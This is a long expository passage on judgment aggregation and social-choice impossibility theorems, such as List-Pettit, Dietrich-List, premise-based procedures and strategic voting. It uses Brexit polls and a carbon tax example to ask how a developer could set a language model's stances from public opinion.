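Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, had to take some particular form. In a YouGov poll reported in What UK Thinks' *Which Brexit outcome would you most support?* (2019), 38% of respondents most wanted to stay, 26% to leave without a deal, 12% to leave on the government's terms, and 11% to leave but remain in the EU's single market and customs union. The three forms of leaving totalled 49%, a majority of those with an opinion, but no single form came close to a majority or matched the support for staying. Four months later, the poll in What UK Thinks' *If you had to choose one outcome of Brexit* (2019) showed the same pattern, with 47% for the three forms of leaving combined, 41% for remaining, and at most 21% for any one form.

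If we treat each answer as accepting one outcome and rejecting the others, a majority of people with an opinion favoured leaving, but majorities also opposed each way of doing it. This contradiction comes entirely from aggregation, because each respondent picked only one outcome and so could not contradict herself.

The apparent contradiction depends partly on whether a poll asks people what they want most or what they would accept. When YouGov asked people to rank four outcomes, 16% put leaving but staying in the single market and customs union first, 50% put it second, and only 5% put it last, while 28% put leaving without a deal first and 46% put it last (What UK Thinks, *With 1 being your most preferred outcome and 4 your least preferred*, 2019). Pagel's *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit* reports a similar survey of more than 5,000 voters, in which a softer Brexit had the fewest first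 choices but won the head-to-head comparisons, with remaining not far behind. Hix, van der Linden and Pickup (2020), in *Majority of Brits want a soft Brexit compromise but Leave voters don't*, also found an overall preference for a softer Brexit when people chose between whole packages.

Comparing separate polls can also make majorities look contradictory when they may not be. Kaye (2019), in *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, noticed that majorities in various polls preferred the government's deal to remaining in the EU, remaining to no deal, and no deal to the government's deal. But these polls used different samples and questions. In a Deltapoll survey that asked for fuller preferences, the government's deal beat both alternatives, so there was no cycle.

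A polarised public can still agree on how the options line up. Preferences are *single-peaked* if everyone places the options in the same order along a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. YouGov argued that Brexit opinion fit the usual left-right model poorly, because remaining and leaving without a deal each divided the public so deeply. But if the line runs from remaining, through a softer Brexit and the government's deal, to no deal, nobody with single-peaked preferences would rank the softer Brexit last, and only 5% did.

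Discussion may bring preferences closer to being single-peaked. In *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues found this shift when they compared people's preferences before and after Deliberative Polls, which survey ordinary citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. The shift reduces the risk of cycles between options, but it does not guarantee consistent majorities on premises and conclusions.

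### Contradictions inside individual voters

Contradictory majorities can also arise because voters contradict themselves. In two preregistered experiments with 500 and 274 participants, Sommer and Lombrozo (*Do Whales Have Hair?*) found individuals who held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. List's model leaves such people out, and he argues that this makes his estimates of the risk too low.

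Overall poll results sometimes prove that some respondents are inconsistent. Suppose that three propositions cannot all be true, like the earlier ones on tax, spending and borrowing. A consistent voter can accept at most two of them, so if every voter were consistent, the three levels of support would add up to at most 200%. If a poll found 75% support for each, the total would be 225%, and at least a quarter of the respondents must have contradicted themselves. With 65% support for each, anywhere from none to most of them could have done so, and we would need each person's answers to all three questions to find out.

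The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can show an inconsistent respondent the conflict in her answers and ask which position she would give up. If every respondent is consistent, there is no such conflict to show them, and the majority positions will remain contradictory unless some respondents change their minds about the issues.

### What a developer would need to measure

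Nobody yet knows how often contradictions would occur across the hundreds of political questions that people ask a language model. Liu and Xia note that a lack of datasets has held back empirical work, partly because courts and similar bodies make few decisions and keep much of the information private. Opinion polls have far more respondents, but they often publish only the total for each question, and few ask the same people about a policy, the reasons for it, and the link between them. The Los Angeles ballots show how individuals combined their votes, but they cover only spending measures in one county in 1990.

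A developer could measure how often contradictory majorities arise on its own agenda, at modest cost, by asking the same respondents about the premises, the link and the conclusion, and recording how each person's answers combine. For a policy with two premises, the most important figure is the share of people who accept both. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the developer could estimate that share to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough unless the public is almost evenly split.

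## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can guarantee consistent positions while keeping a few basic features of majority voting. A developer whose polls produce contradictory majorities could raise the level of support that a proposition needs, or give some respondents more weight, but any rule that guarantees consistency will lack at least one of those features. Later theorems extended the result to many more rules and agendas. Each theorem lists some conditions and shows that no acceptable rule meets them all. How much this matters depends on whether a developer should want a rule that meets those conditions.

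### Six conditions on an aggregation rule

Suppose there are *n* voters, and let *J*ᵢ be the judgment set of voter *i*. The list (*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) is a *profile*, which a developer can think of as its complete poll data. An aggregation rule *F* turns each profile into a collective judgment set *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ). Let *D* be the set of all complete and consistent judgment sets on the agenda. In the carbon tax example, *D* has four members.

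*Universal domain* requires the rule to work whatever consistent views the voters hold. Formally, *F* must give a result for every profile whose members all belong to *D*. A developer could not assume that its public can be ordered from left to right, or discard a poll because the answers are hard to combine. With 100 voters and four possible judgment sets, the rule must handle 4¹⁰⁰ profiles, or about 10⁶⁰.

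*Collective rationality* requires the result to be complete and consistent, so *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) must belong to *D*. A model would violate this condition if it contradicted itself or declined to take a side on the carbon tax.

*Anonymity* requires *F* to return the same result if we shuffle the judgment sets among the voters. This prevents a developer from giving extra weight to experts, paying customers or its own staff.

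*Independence* requires the collective position on a proposition to depend only on what individuals think of that proposition. Formally, if the same voters accept A in two profiles, *F* must accept A in both or in neither. To set the model's stance on the carbon tax, a developer would look only at answers to the carbon tax question and ignore what the same people said about emissions and energy prices. Anyone who polls issue by issue and adopts each result is following this condition. The condition also offers some protection against manipulation by whoever writes the questions. Mongin, in *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), points out that under independence nobody can change the result on one proposition by adding others to the agenda or withdrawing them, although the choice of language in which to frame the propositions can still influence the outcome.

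*Systematicity* combines independence with the requirement that the rule treat all propositions alike. If the voters who accept A in one profile are exactly those who accept B in another, *F* must accept A in the first profile if and only if it accepts B in the second. A developer would have to apply the same standard of support to every proposition, so it could not require a two-thirds majority to endorse a new tax but only a simple majority to reject one.

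Finally, *unanimity preservation* requires *F* to accept any proposition in every voter's judgment set. If all the respondents think that a carbon tax would cut emissions faster, the model must accept that claim too. The condition has to be stated, even though it looks obvious, because without it some very odd rules remain.

With an odd number of voters, majority voting meets all of these conditions except collective rationality.

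### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit's theorem covers any agenda that contains two unconnected propositions and a third that holds exactly when both of them do. On such an agenda, no aggregation rule meets universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity together. The carbon tax agenda is of this kind. Endriss (2016), in a handbook chapter also called *Judgment Aggregation*, gives a proof that needs only counting. With 101 voters, it uses this profile:

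| Voters | p: faster cuts are worth higher prices | q: the tax would cut emissions faster | r: introduce the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 49 | No | No | No |

1. Count the supporters of p, q and not-r. Each has exactly 51.
2. By systematicity, the rule may consider only which voters accept a proposition, and not which proposition it is. By anonymity, it may consider only how many they are. Since p, q and not-r have equal support, the rule must accept all three or none of them.
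3. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q together require r.
4. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept not-p, not-q and r. That is also a contradiction, because r requires both p and q.

The same argument works for any odd number of voters from three up. With an even number, the conflict is simpler. If half the voters accept p and half reject it, p and not-p have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

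The proof does not assume *monotonicity*, economists' term for the condition that more support is better for a proposition. It therefore also covers strange rules, such as accepting whatever an odd number of voters accept, which fails on this profile too. Endriss shows that, for an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only monotonic rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and always accepts exactly one of each proposition and its negation. A developer who wants all these properties must therefore use majority voting, which can produce contradictions.

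Giving up one condition is enough to escape the theorem, but some of the ways to do so are ones nobody would want. For example, a dictatorship violates only anonymity. A developer that ignored the poll and always installed the same consistent positions would violate only systematicity, since List and Pettit did not require unanimity preservation.

### When only dictatorships remain

List and Pettit's systematicity condition may be too strong, since a developer might reasonably use different standards for different kinds of proposition. Later theorems therefore weakened systematicity to independence, and anonymity to the requirement that no single voter always decides every proposition. On many agendas, even these weaker requirements cannot all be met. Dietrich and List (2005) proved in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* that if an agenda's propositions are linked richly enough, the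 only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation are dictatorships. Dokow and Holzman proved this independently, and also showed that, with at least three voters, the result holds only for such agendas.

"Richly enough" means that the agenda meets two conditions. The first is that it is *path-connected*, meaning that we can get from any proposition to any other through a chain of steps in which each proposition *forces* the next. One proposition forces another if accepting it, together with some further propositions on the agenda, commits us to the other. Those further propositions must be compatible with the first and must not commit us to the second on their own. The second condition is that the agenda contains at least one minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we reverse an even number of its members.

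Whether the carbon tax agenda passes this test depends on whether the public votes on the link between the propositions. Mongin draws the same contrast for the agenda of a court. Suppose first that voters can accept or reject the link, which is the claim that r holds exactly when p and q both do. Then there is a chain from not-p to p. If p and the link are both false, r must be true, because a false link means that r and "both p and q" differ. If r is true and the link holds, p must be true. Similar chains join every other pair, so the agenda is path-connected. The agenda also passes the second part of the test. The set {p, q, link, not-r} is minimally inconsistent, and reversing p and q makes it consistent, since it is then the view of the voters who accept the link but reject both premises.

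Now suppose that everyone takes the link for granted, as in the original example. If p is false, r must be false. If r is false and p is true, q must be false. Every chain that begins with a rejection leads only to further rejections, so the agenda is not path-connected. A rule other than dictatorship therefore survives, which is to accept each of p, q and r if all the voters accept it and reject it otherwise. This rule is always consistent, treats all voters alike, and decides each proposition separately. But it is useless, because one opponent of the carbon tax among 100 voters would make the model reject it. *Judgment aggregation: a survey* (List and Puppe, 2007) reports that on agendas where premises settle a conclusion in this way, the remaining monotonic rules all give vetoes of this kind to some fixed group of voters.

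These differences are easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only dictatorships remain for the court's agenda when the link is not put to a vote. The rule of unanimous acceptance is a counterexample to that claim.

| Agenda | Monotonic rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation |
|---|---|
| Voting age at 16 in all elections, and in local elections | Majority voting, among others |
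| Carbon tax, with the link taken for granted | Only rules that give each member of a fixed group a veto on acceptance |
| Carbon tax, with the link put to the vote | Only dictatorships |
| Ranking a tax, regulation and subsidies | Only dictatorships |

The last row is Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting, published by Kenneth Arrow in 1951. It concerns rules that combine every possible set of individual rankings of at least three options into a collective ranking. If rankings cannot contain ties, the only such rules that respect unanimous preferences and compare each pair of options using only the voters' views on that pair are dictatorships. Dietrich and List derive this from their own theorem by treating each comparison, such as "the tax is better than regulation", as a proposition, which produces an agenda rich enough for their theorem to apply.

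The argument that a single voter ends up with all the power follows how influence spreads along the links. A group *carries* a proposition if the rule accepts it whenever all the group's members, and no one else, accept it. The carbon tax agenda with the link included is an example.

1. Suppose that a group carries p. Let every voter accept q and the link, let the members of the group accept p and r, and let everyone else reject both. The rule must accept q and the link, because they are unanimous, and p, because the group carries it. It must therefore accept r, which only the group accepts, so the group carries r as well. The same reasoning applies at each step of each chain, and on a path-connected agenda a group that carries one proposition carries them all.
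2. Suppose that the 68 voters who accept p carry it and the 62 who accept q carry it, while everyone accepts the link. The rule must then accept r, which only the 35 voters in both groups support. So those 35 carry r against the other 65, and by the first step they carry everything. In general, if two groups each carry everything, so does their overlap.
3. Whenever voters divide over a proposition, the rule has to accept it or its negation, so one of the two camps carries the day. Take a group that carries everything, and split off some of its members. Either those members carry everything, or all the other voters do. In the second case, the overlap between the other voters and the original group carries everything. Either way, we have found a smaller group with full control.
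4. Repeat this until one voter is left. No group that excludes her can carry anything, because its overlap with her would be empty, and an empty group cannot prevail against a unanimous public.

In the version with a fixed link, the argument fails at its first step. A group can be able to secure not-r without being able to secure r, because no chain leads from a rejection back to an acceptance. For example, under the rule of unanimous acceptance, a single opponent of the tax can secure not-r, but only the whole electorate can secure r.

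An agenda that fails the test may still have no tolerable rule. Adding an unrelated proposition, such as a lower voting age, to a climate agenda that passes makes the agenda fail, because no position on carbon taxes implies a position on the voting age. But the only additional rules this allows may be ones that let one voter dictate climate policy while a majority sets the voting age.

The result of the test can also depend on what "if" means. In the formal argument, anyone who rejects both p and the link must accept the tax. In ordinary speech, a person could think that faster cuts are not worth the price, deny that p and q settle the question, and still oppose the tax. On that looser reading, rejecting the link commits her to nothing else, and the carbon tax agenda no longer passes the test. List and Puppe describe a rule that exploits a similar looser reading. Voters judge whether current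 emissions lead to global warming, whether emissions should fall if they do, and whether emissions should fall. A simple majority decides the last question, while each of the other two propositions needs at least three quarters of the vote to pass. The result is always complete and consistent. But the rule is a poor guide for a model that talks to the public, because the model would deny that emissions cause warming even if 74% of voters believed they do.

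The theorem also extends beyond plain factual claims. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) proved a dictatorship result for some agendas that contain only claims about what must be true, or about what must and may be true, all built from a single proposition. A model that spoke only about what must or may be true might therefore not avoid the problem.

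### Numerical answers and strategic voters

Dietrich and List, in their 2026 paper, proved a theorem that requires less of the agenda and covers numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. It applies whenever some minimally inconsistent combination of answers involves more than two issues. That includes the carbon tax agenda with its link taken for granted, and also the rate, tonnage and revenue of a carbon tax. In such cases no rule can meet six conditions. Four are familiar: universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence. The other two are new:

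- *Pairwise neutrality* concerns a public that divides between just two complete packages of answers. If one package wins when a certain group supports it and everyone else supports the other, then the other must win when the two camps trade packages.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity* requires the result to stay the same if one more person switches to the package that has already won.

Pairwise neutrality rules out unanimous acceptance, the rule that accepts a proposition only if every voter does. If 99 voters accept p, q and r and one rejects all three, the rule rejects all three. It still rejects them if the two camps swap views, although neutrality requires the outcome to switch too. Averaging fails reinforcement monotonicity because a voter who adopts the group's answer can change it. Suppose half the voters estimate a quantity at 10 and half at 20, giving an average of 15. If someone who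 answered 10 switches to 15, the average rises above 15. Taking the median meets every condition except collective rationality, and choosing the most common complete set of judgments meets every condition except independence.

Dietrich and List think the first three conditions and pairwise neutrality are hard to give up, but that independence and reinforcement monotonicity are easier to question. Independence requires the collective view on GDP to ignore what people think about productivity and employment, even though those two determine GDP. I think this objection is even stronger for a policy whose whole justification rests on its premises.

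The best reply is that independence removes the incentive to answer dishonestly. By the paper's definition, a voter can *manipulate* an issue if the collective result differs from her view when she answers honestly, and some dishonest set of answers would move it closer to her view. Averages can be manipulated in this way. Someone who thinks that other people underestimate the damage from emissions can pull the average up by exaggerating her own estimate. She can't do this to a median, because once her answer is above the middle, raising it further has no effect. But the medians on different issues can contradict one another.

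A rule that violates independence can be manipulated in a different way. If the model's stance on the tax depends partly on answers about energy prices, then in some profile a voter can shift that stance by lying about energy prices. Dietrich and List prove that any rule with a universal domain that nobody can manipulate must satisfy both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. So on connected issues, no rule can be immune to manipulation and also satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. For yes-or-no questions, List and Puppe report that a rule with a universal domain is immune if and only if it is independent and monotonic.

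This makes giving up independence a bigger drawback than it first appears, but the theorem doesn't show how often anyone would benefit from lying. A rule counts as manipulable even if only one voter could benefit, in only one profile. That voter would need to know a good deal about other people's answers, and she might care about answering truthfully. In a poll of thousands, one dishonest answer will rarely change the result. An organised campaign that tells its supporters how to answer is a more serious risk, particularly if the developer publishes its rule in advance.

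### When the developer samples issues as well as people

All these theorems assume that every voter judges the whole agenda. But in preference training, each rater sees only a few prompts, and nobody can rate every question that users might ask. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proposes a theory of such cases as a model of AI alignment. A mechanism receives a random sample of pairs, each containing one issue and one person's ranking of the possible outcomes on that issue. It must use this sample to rank the outcomes on every issue, including issues outside the sample.

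The mechanism may choose only from a fixed set of permitted combinations, so the choice on one issue can limit the choices on others. For a language model, Qiu takes the permitted combinations to be those that training could produce.

When each issue has only two outcomes, majority vote on a large enough sample comes close to the best average agreement with the whole population that any permitted combination could achieve. Qiu defines majority vote as the permitted combination that agrees with the most sampled answers. This differs from taking the majority's side on each proposition, and is closer to the distance-based rules that a later section examines. The sample needed grows with the flexibility of the permitted set, which Qiu measures by the largest number of issues on which every pattern of answers is possible. For the carbon tax agenda with its fixed link, that number is two, because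 p and q can take any combination of values, and those values determine r. Halving the tolerated error requires roughly four times as many answers.

Impossibility returns when issues have three or more outcomes. Qiu sets out three conditions, each of which must hold with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows:

- The mechanism does not reverse a unanimous preference between two outcomes if it could respect that preference and leave everything else unchanged.
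- Its ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the population divides between those two.
- It settles on one order for two outcomes unless the population is evenly split between them.

If every combination of rankings is permitted, no mechanism can meet all three conditions. The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's theorem, one issue at a time. It needs no separate condition to rule out dictatorship because the mechanism does not distinguish between people.

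A second theorem allows the issues to constrain one another. On each issue, an arrow runs from outcome A to outcome B if every permitted combination that ranks B above A is still permitted after swapping the two and changing nothing else. If the arrows on any issue form a loop through at least three outcomes, the impossibility holds, with the second and third conditions now applying only to pairs of outcomes that have arrows in both directions.

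Qiu illustrates this with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for several defendants. One defendant stole $5,000 and another $50,000, and the jurors think it unfair to punish the first more harshly than the second. Moving a milder sentence up the first defendant's ranking never violates this constraint, but moving a harsher one up can. The arrows therefore run only from milder to harsher sentences and form no loop. A third defendant faces an unrelated charge of fraud. Her sentences can be ranked in any order, however the other two defendants are treated, so the arrows run in every direction and form loops. By the same reasoning, if a model could rank a carbon tax, regulation and subsidies in any order, whatever its other positions, the impossibility would arise on that issue alone.

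The absence of loops is less informative. For any loop-free pattern of arrows, Qiu constructs at least one permitted set that has those arrows, and possibly additional ones, and for which some mechanism meets the conditions. It is not known whether such a mechanism exists for every permitted set with loop-free arrows.

In judgment aggregation, links between propositions cause the problem, and unconnected yes-or-no questions are harmless. In Qiu's setting, a single unconnected issue with three outcomes is enough to produce an impossibility, and links to other issues can remove it by deleting arrows. The impossibility theorems therefore do not apply to the carbon tax agenda, where every answer is yes or no. The permitted combinations also include inconsistent ones, because training can easily produce a model that contradicts itself. A developer who used Qiu's majority vote would have to exclude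 those combinations in a separate step.

### Which condition to give up

Dietrich and List value their 2005 theorems mainly for showing which conditions a group must relax. They reject reading them as proof that democratic aggregation is impossible, as people sometimes do with results like these. The theorems are about guarantees, so a rule fails if it breaks one condition in one profile out of 10⁶⁰. Majority voting could still give consistent positions on every poll a particular developer runs. It always will if the agenda has no minimally inconsistent set of more than two propositions.

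Several procedures guarantee a complete and consistent set of positions without a dictator. They count every voter equally and are democratic in any ordinary sense of the word, but they violate independence. The theorems count against the simplest version of public control, in which a developer settles each of the model's stances by looking only at the answers to that one question.

Giving up anonymity helps little. When the issues on the agenda are richly linked, giving experts extra weight doesn't solve the inconsistency problem unless one expert has all the weight, and a panel of experts would face the same problem among its own members.

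| Procedure | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority voting on each proposition | Collective rationality, because the positions may be inconsistent |
| Majority voting, but only where voters' views line up suitably | Universal domain |
| The public decides the premises and the model deduces the conclusion | Independence, and therefore systematicity |
| The public decides propositions in a fixed order, and earlier results bind later ones | Independence |
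| The model takes the consistent position closest to the voters' views | Independence |
| The model adopts the most common complete judgment set | Independence |
| The public decides only the conclusion | Collective rationality, because the model has no stance on the premises |
| The model takes a position only when support is very high | Collective rationality, because some propositions get no stance |
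| Some propositions need more support than their negations | Systematicity, though not independence |
| One person's judgments always prevail | Anonymity |
| The developer installs the same positions whatever the public thinks | Systematicity and unanimity preservation |

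## What happens if the public decides the premises and the model deduces the rest?

Under the *premise-based procedure*, the developer divides the agenda into premises, which are the reasons for a policy, and conclusions. The developer adopts the public's majority view on each premise, and the model accepts whatever conclusions follow. In the carbon tax example, the premises are p (cutting emissions faster is worth higher energy prices) and q (a carbon tax would cut emissions faster). They pass with 68 and 62 votes, so the model accepts r and supports the tax.

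The three stances are consistent, and a user who asks the model to justify the tax gets two reasons that most of the public accepts. But 65 of the 100 voters oppose the tax. The developer overrules them without weighing their votes on r, because the procedure uses only the votes on the premises and the developer need not collect any on r.

### Why let the reasons decide?

Pettit prefers the coherence side of the discursive dilemma, and calls this choice "collectivising" reason. He argues from republican political theory, which holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Citizens therefore need to be able to contest public decisions, which is hard if the group that made them has no reasons it will stand by.

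In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List separates two demands in arguments of this kind: a group should be able to give reasons to justify what it does, and its judgments should be coherent across issues and over time. We normally expect both of any individual we take seriously. They also suit a language model, since users often ask it to explain its answers, and its view on whether faster cuts are worth the price will affect its answers on petrol cars, air travel and home heating.

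The democratic objection is that the public has considered this tax and rejected it. Pettit (2004) acknowledges in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that the deliberative and democratic parts of the ideal often conflict. None of the 65 opponents has made a mistake in reasoning. They may also care much more about the tax, which they would have to pay, than about the model's position on the premises.

The procedure can also block a policy that everyone wants. List imagines legislators who all wish to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its biodiversity, some for its religious significance and some for the tourists it attracts. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify protection, but a majority rejects each of them, so a premise-based vote would leave the habitat unprotected.

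Pettit argues that a group's positions should fit together, but that doesn't mean the premises should prevail. He points out that a group could instead keep its conclusion and revise a premise. A model could oppose the carbon tax, as most voters do, and restore consistency by denying that the tax would cut emissions faster.

### Which propositions should come first?

The premise-based procedure is one of a larger family, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *sequential priority rules*. The developer puts the propositions in a fixed order and goes through them one at a time. If the stances already adopted settle the next proposition, the model takes the stance that they require. Otherwise, it takes the majority's side. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order. In the carbon tax example, whichever proposition comes last goes against its majority:

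| Last in the order | Majority that loses | Model's stances |
|---|---|---|
| r | The 65 who oppose the tax | p, q, r |
| q | The 62 who think the tax would cut emissions faster | p, not-q, not-r |
| p | The 68 who think faster cuts are worth the price | not-p, q, not-r |

The order in which stances are set makes no difference if the majority positions are consistent, because earlier stances never force the model to depart from a later majority. When the positions are inconsistent, whoever sets the order has considerable power. List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, proves that groups sometimes cannot avoid this dependence on order, and that it lets the person who sets the agenda manipulate their decisions.

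People also reason from conclusions back to premises. Someone who is confident that a carbon tax would be a disaster may infer that one of the arguments for it must be wrong. The developer needs a reason to treat p and q as more basic than r, and the votes are not one.

The wording of the premises matters as much as their order. Suppose the developer merges p and q into a single question about whether a carbon tax would bring faster cuts that are worth the higher prices. Only 35 voters would say yes, and the model would oppose the tax. Splitting a premise has the opposite effect. If 45% of voters think a tax would reduce the world's emissions, that premise fails. But 60% might accept that it would reduce emissions at home, and a different 60% might accept that factories would not move abroad. If the developer asks about these two points separately, both pass. A voter who accepts a compound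 claim must accept each of its parts, so each part has at least as much support as the whole, and breaking an argument into smaller steps makes its conclusion easier to reach.

For the procedure to guarantee a complete and consistent set of stances, the premises must meet two conditions:

- They must be logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is possible. If the developer counted p, q and r all as premises, the procedure would be the same as majority voting on every proposition, with the same contradiction.
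- They must settle everything else on the agenda. If many voters think that the tax's effect on poor households also matters, then p and q don't determine whether to introduce it, and the model may have no stance to deduce.

Endriss shows that both conditions hold if the premises are the simplest statements on the agenda and every other proposition is a logical combination of them. If the number of voters is also odd, no premise can tie, so the result is always complete and consistent, and a computer can find it quickly. But few policies have a complete list of simple, independent premises that everyone accepts as the right ones.

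### Supporting a policy that nobody supports

A vote on premises can defeat a policy that everyone supports, as the habitat example shows, and it can also lead a model to support a policy that everyone opposes. Suppose all voters agree that a carbon tax is justified only if it also meets a third condition, that poor households could afford it. A different third of the voters rejects each premise and accepts the other two. Each premise then passes with two thirds of the vote, so the model supports the tax even though every voter thinks one of the conditions fails.

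Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, worked out which agendas allow such results. They considered every rule that decides each premise by looking only at voters' views on that premise, and that accepts any premise on which the voters are unanimous. They then added a modest requirement on behalf of the conclusions, that the rule must also accept any conclusion that all the voters accept. The outcome depends on four features of the agenda, counting the negation of a premise as a premise too:

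- (a) Some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises.
- (b) Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if we reverse an even number of the premises in it.
- (c) The premises are path-connected: a chain of premises, each forcing the next, leads from any one to any other.
- (d) Any complete and consistent set of views on the premises settles everything else.

If there are at least three voters and the agenda has the first three features, the only rules that always give complete and consistent results are those under which one voter dictates every premise. If the agenda also has the fourth feature, that voter dictates the conclusions as well. The converses also hold, so if any of the four features is missing, some rule other than a full dictatorship always gives complete and consistent results. That rule may not be majority voting, however. Among rules that, like majority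 voting, treat all premises alike and never count extra support against a premise, feature (a) alone leaves only dictatorships over the premises.

The original carbon tax example, with two premises and an agreed link, lacks feature (a), so majority voting on the premises never overrides a unanimous public. If both premises pass, the two majorities share at least one voter, who therefore supports the tax. A developer using the premise-based procedure for this agenda would still sometimes go against a majority, even a large one.

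With three premises, the developer can restore this protection by rejecting any premise that doesn't win more than two thirds of the vote. If every voter rejects at least one of the three, support for the premises adds up to at most 200%, so they cannot all pass. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because accepting a premise takes more votes than rejecting it. But the threshold rises with the number of premises. With ten, each would need more than 90%, and the model would have to deny many things that nearly everyone believes.

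Putting the link to a vote also makes it a third premise. Suppose one third of voters accept p and q but deny the link from them to the tax, one third accept the link and p but not q, and the rest accept the link and q but not p. Every voter can then oppose the tax, but p, q and the link each win two thirds of the vote, so a model that deduces its stance from them must support it. In strict logic this agenda has all four features, so even a higher threshold doesn't help.

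Dietrich and Mongin prefer the looser, everyday reading of "if" for such links. They examine policy agendas whose premises are facts, values and conditional statements that lead from these to a decision. Features (c) and (d) then fail, so rules other than dictatorship are possible. But feature (a) usually still holds, so majority voting on the premises can still override a unanimous public.

### Lying about the premises

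Voters who understand the procedure may not answer honestly. In the carbon tax example, 33 voters accept p but oppose the tax because they think it would not cut emissions faster. If 19 of them falsely deny p, its support falls from 68 to 49. The model then rejects p and therefore the tax. The developer cannot detect the lie by checking for contradictions, because rejecting p, q and r is consistent. The 27 voters who accept only q could also defeat the tax if just 13 of them lied, which would bring support for q down to 49.

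Like any rule that violates independence, this one is open to manipulation. Here the lie also affects every other climate question, because the model will now apply the premise that faster cuts are not worth higher energy prices. That premise contradicts what 68 voters believe, including those who lied.

Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on what the voter cares about. A voter who accepts only p disagrees with the model about q and r if everyone is honest, and about p and q if the lie succeeds. She gains nothing if she cares equally about all three propositions, but she gains a great deal if she mainly cares about the tax.

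When several policies rest on the same premise, even voters who care equally about every premise and policy can gain by lying. Endriss gives an example with three voters, three premises and two policies. Premise A would justify both policies, premise B only the first and premise C only the second. One voter rejects all three premises, another accepts only A, and the third accepts only B and C. If they answer honestly, every premise fails by two votes to one, so both policies fail too. The third voter then disagrees with four of the five results. If she pretends to accept A, it passes and so do both policies, and she disagrees only with the three results on the premises.

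Endriss also reports that working out whether a voter could gain by lying is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection on an agenda like the carbon tax, where the useful lie is obvious. A campaign against the tax could tell its supporters to deny both premises. If all 65 opponents did so, each premise would have 35 supporters. The model would then oppose the tax, as it would if the public had voted on it directly, but the developer would have a false record of what the public thinks about emissions and energy prices.

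### Can experts decide the facts and the public decide the values?

Whether a carbon tax would cut emissions faster is a question for economists and climate scientists, while whether faster cuts are worth higher energy prices is largely a question of values. In an attractive variant of the premise-based procedure, experts would decide the first premise and the public the second, and the model would deduce its stance on the tax from both. The public would then control the aims of policy without having to judge technical claims.

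Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, identify a difficulty with any such division. Take an electorate of 10 climate economists and 90 other voters:

| | p: faster cuts are worth higher prices | q: the tax would cut emissions faster | r: introduce the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 economists | No | Yes | No |
| 90 other voters | Yes | No | No |
| Model | Yes (the public decides) | Yes (the economists decide) | Yes (follows from p and q) |

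All 100 people oppose the tax, but the model supports it. With two premises, this can happen when a different group decides each one, but not when everyone votes on both.

Their theorem shows how general the conflict is. An agenda is *connected* if any two of its propositions, or their negations, can clash in the presence of others that are compatible with each of them separately. In the carbon tax example, p and q clash if we also accept not-r. On a connected agenda, no rule can do all of the following:

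1. produce consistent results whatever consistent views people hold
2. give each of two separate groups the final say on at least one proposition
3. accept every proposition that all the voters accept

A group counts as having the final say even if it can decide its proposition only when all its members agree. A rule of this kind always exists for agendas that are not connected.

The theorem generalises a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen about private choices, which is why Dietrich and List call it a liberal paradox. In their version of Sen's story, Lewd wants to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and wants Prude to read it too. Prude would prefer that neither read it, but if Lewd does, Prude thinks he should read it too, to know what Lewd has been exposed to. If each decides for himself whether to read it, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both wanted Prude to read it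 if Lewd did.

Dietrich and List suggest three ways out. The first is for people to defer to each group on its own area. If at least one voter adopts the economists' view of q and the public's view of p, she will support the tax, and the opposition will no longer be unanimous. This technically satisfies the condition, but the model could still support a tax that 99 of 100 people oppose. The second is for people to form no view on questions outside their own area. Voters who leave the effect on emissions to the economists can't oppose the tax on the ground that it would not work. The third is to give groups control only over propositions that have no bearing on one another. That defeats the purpose here, because the developer wants to combine the experts' facts with the public's values.

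If none of these applies, the developer must limit the experts' and the public's authority or be willing to override a unanimous view. Overriding it is easier to defend than it first appears, because nobody opposes the tax on the basis of a judgment that the division of labour entrusts to them. The economists oppose it because of a value judgment on which the public has outvoted them, and the other voters oppose it because of a factual judgment that the economists reject. The developer would still have to explain why a publicly steered model argues for a policy that no member of the public wants.

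This approach would also have to separate facts from values more cleanly than the example suggests. Whether faster cuts are worth higher prices depends on how much faster the cuts would be and how much prices would rise, which are also questions for economists.

### Which procedure is right more often?

On factual questions, Dietrich and List treat the choice between experts and a unanimous public as a matter of accuracy. We can ask the same thing about voting on premises and voting on conclusions. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, compared the two for a conclusion that is true exactly when all its premises are. They assumed that:

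- the premises are independent of one another and equally likely to be true
- every voter has the same chance of judging each premise correctly
- voters make their judgments independently, and each voter's views are consistent

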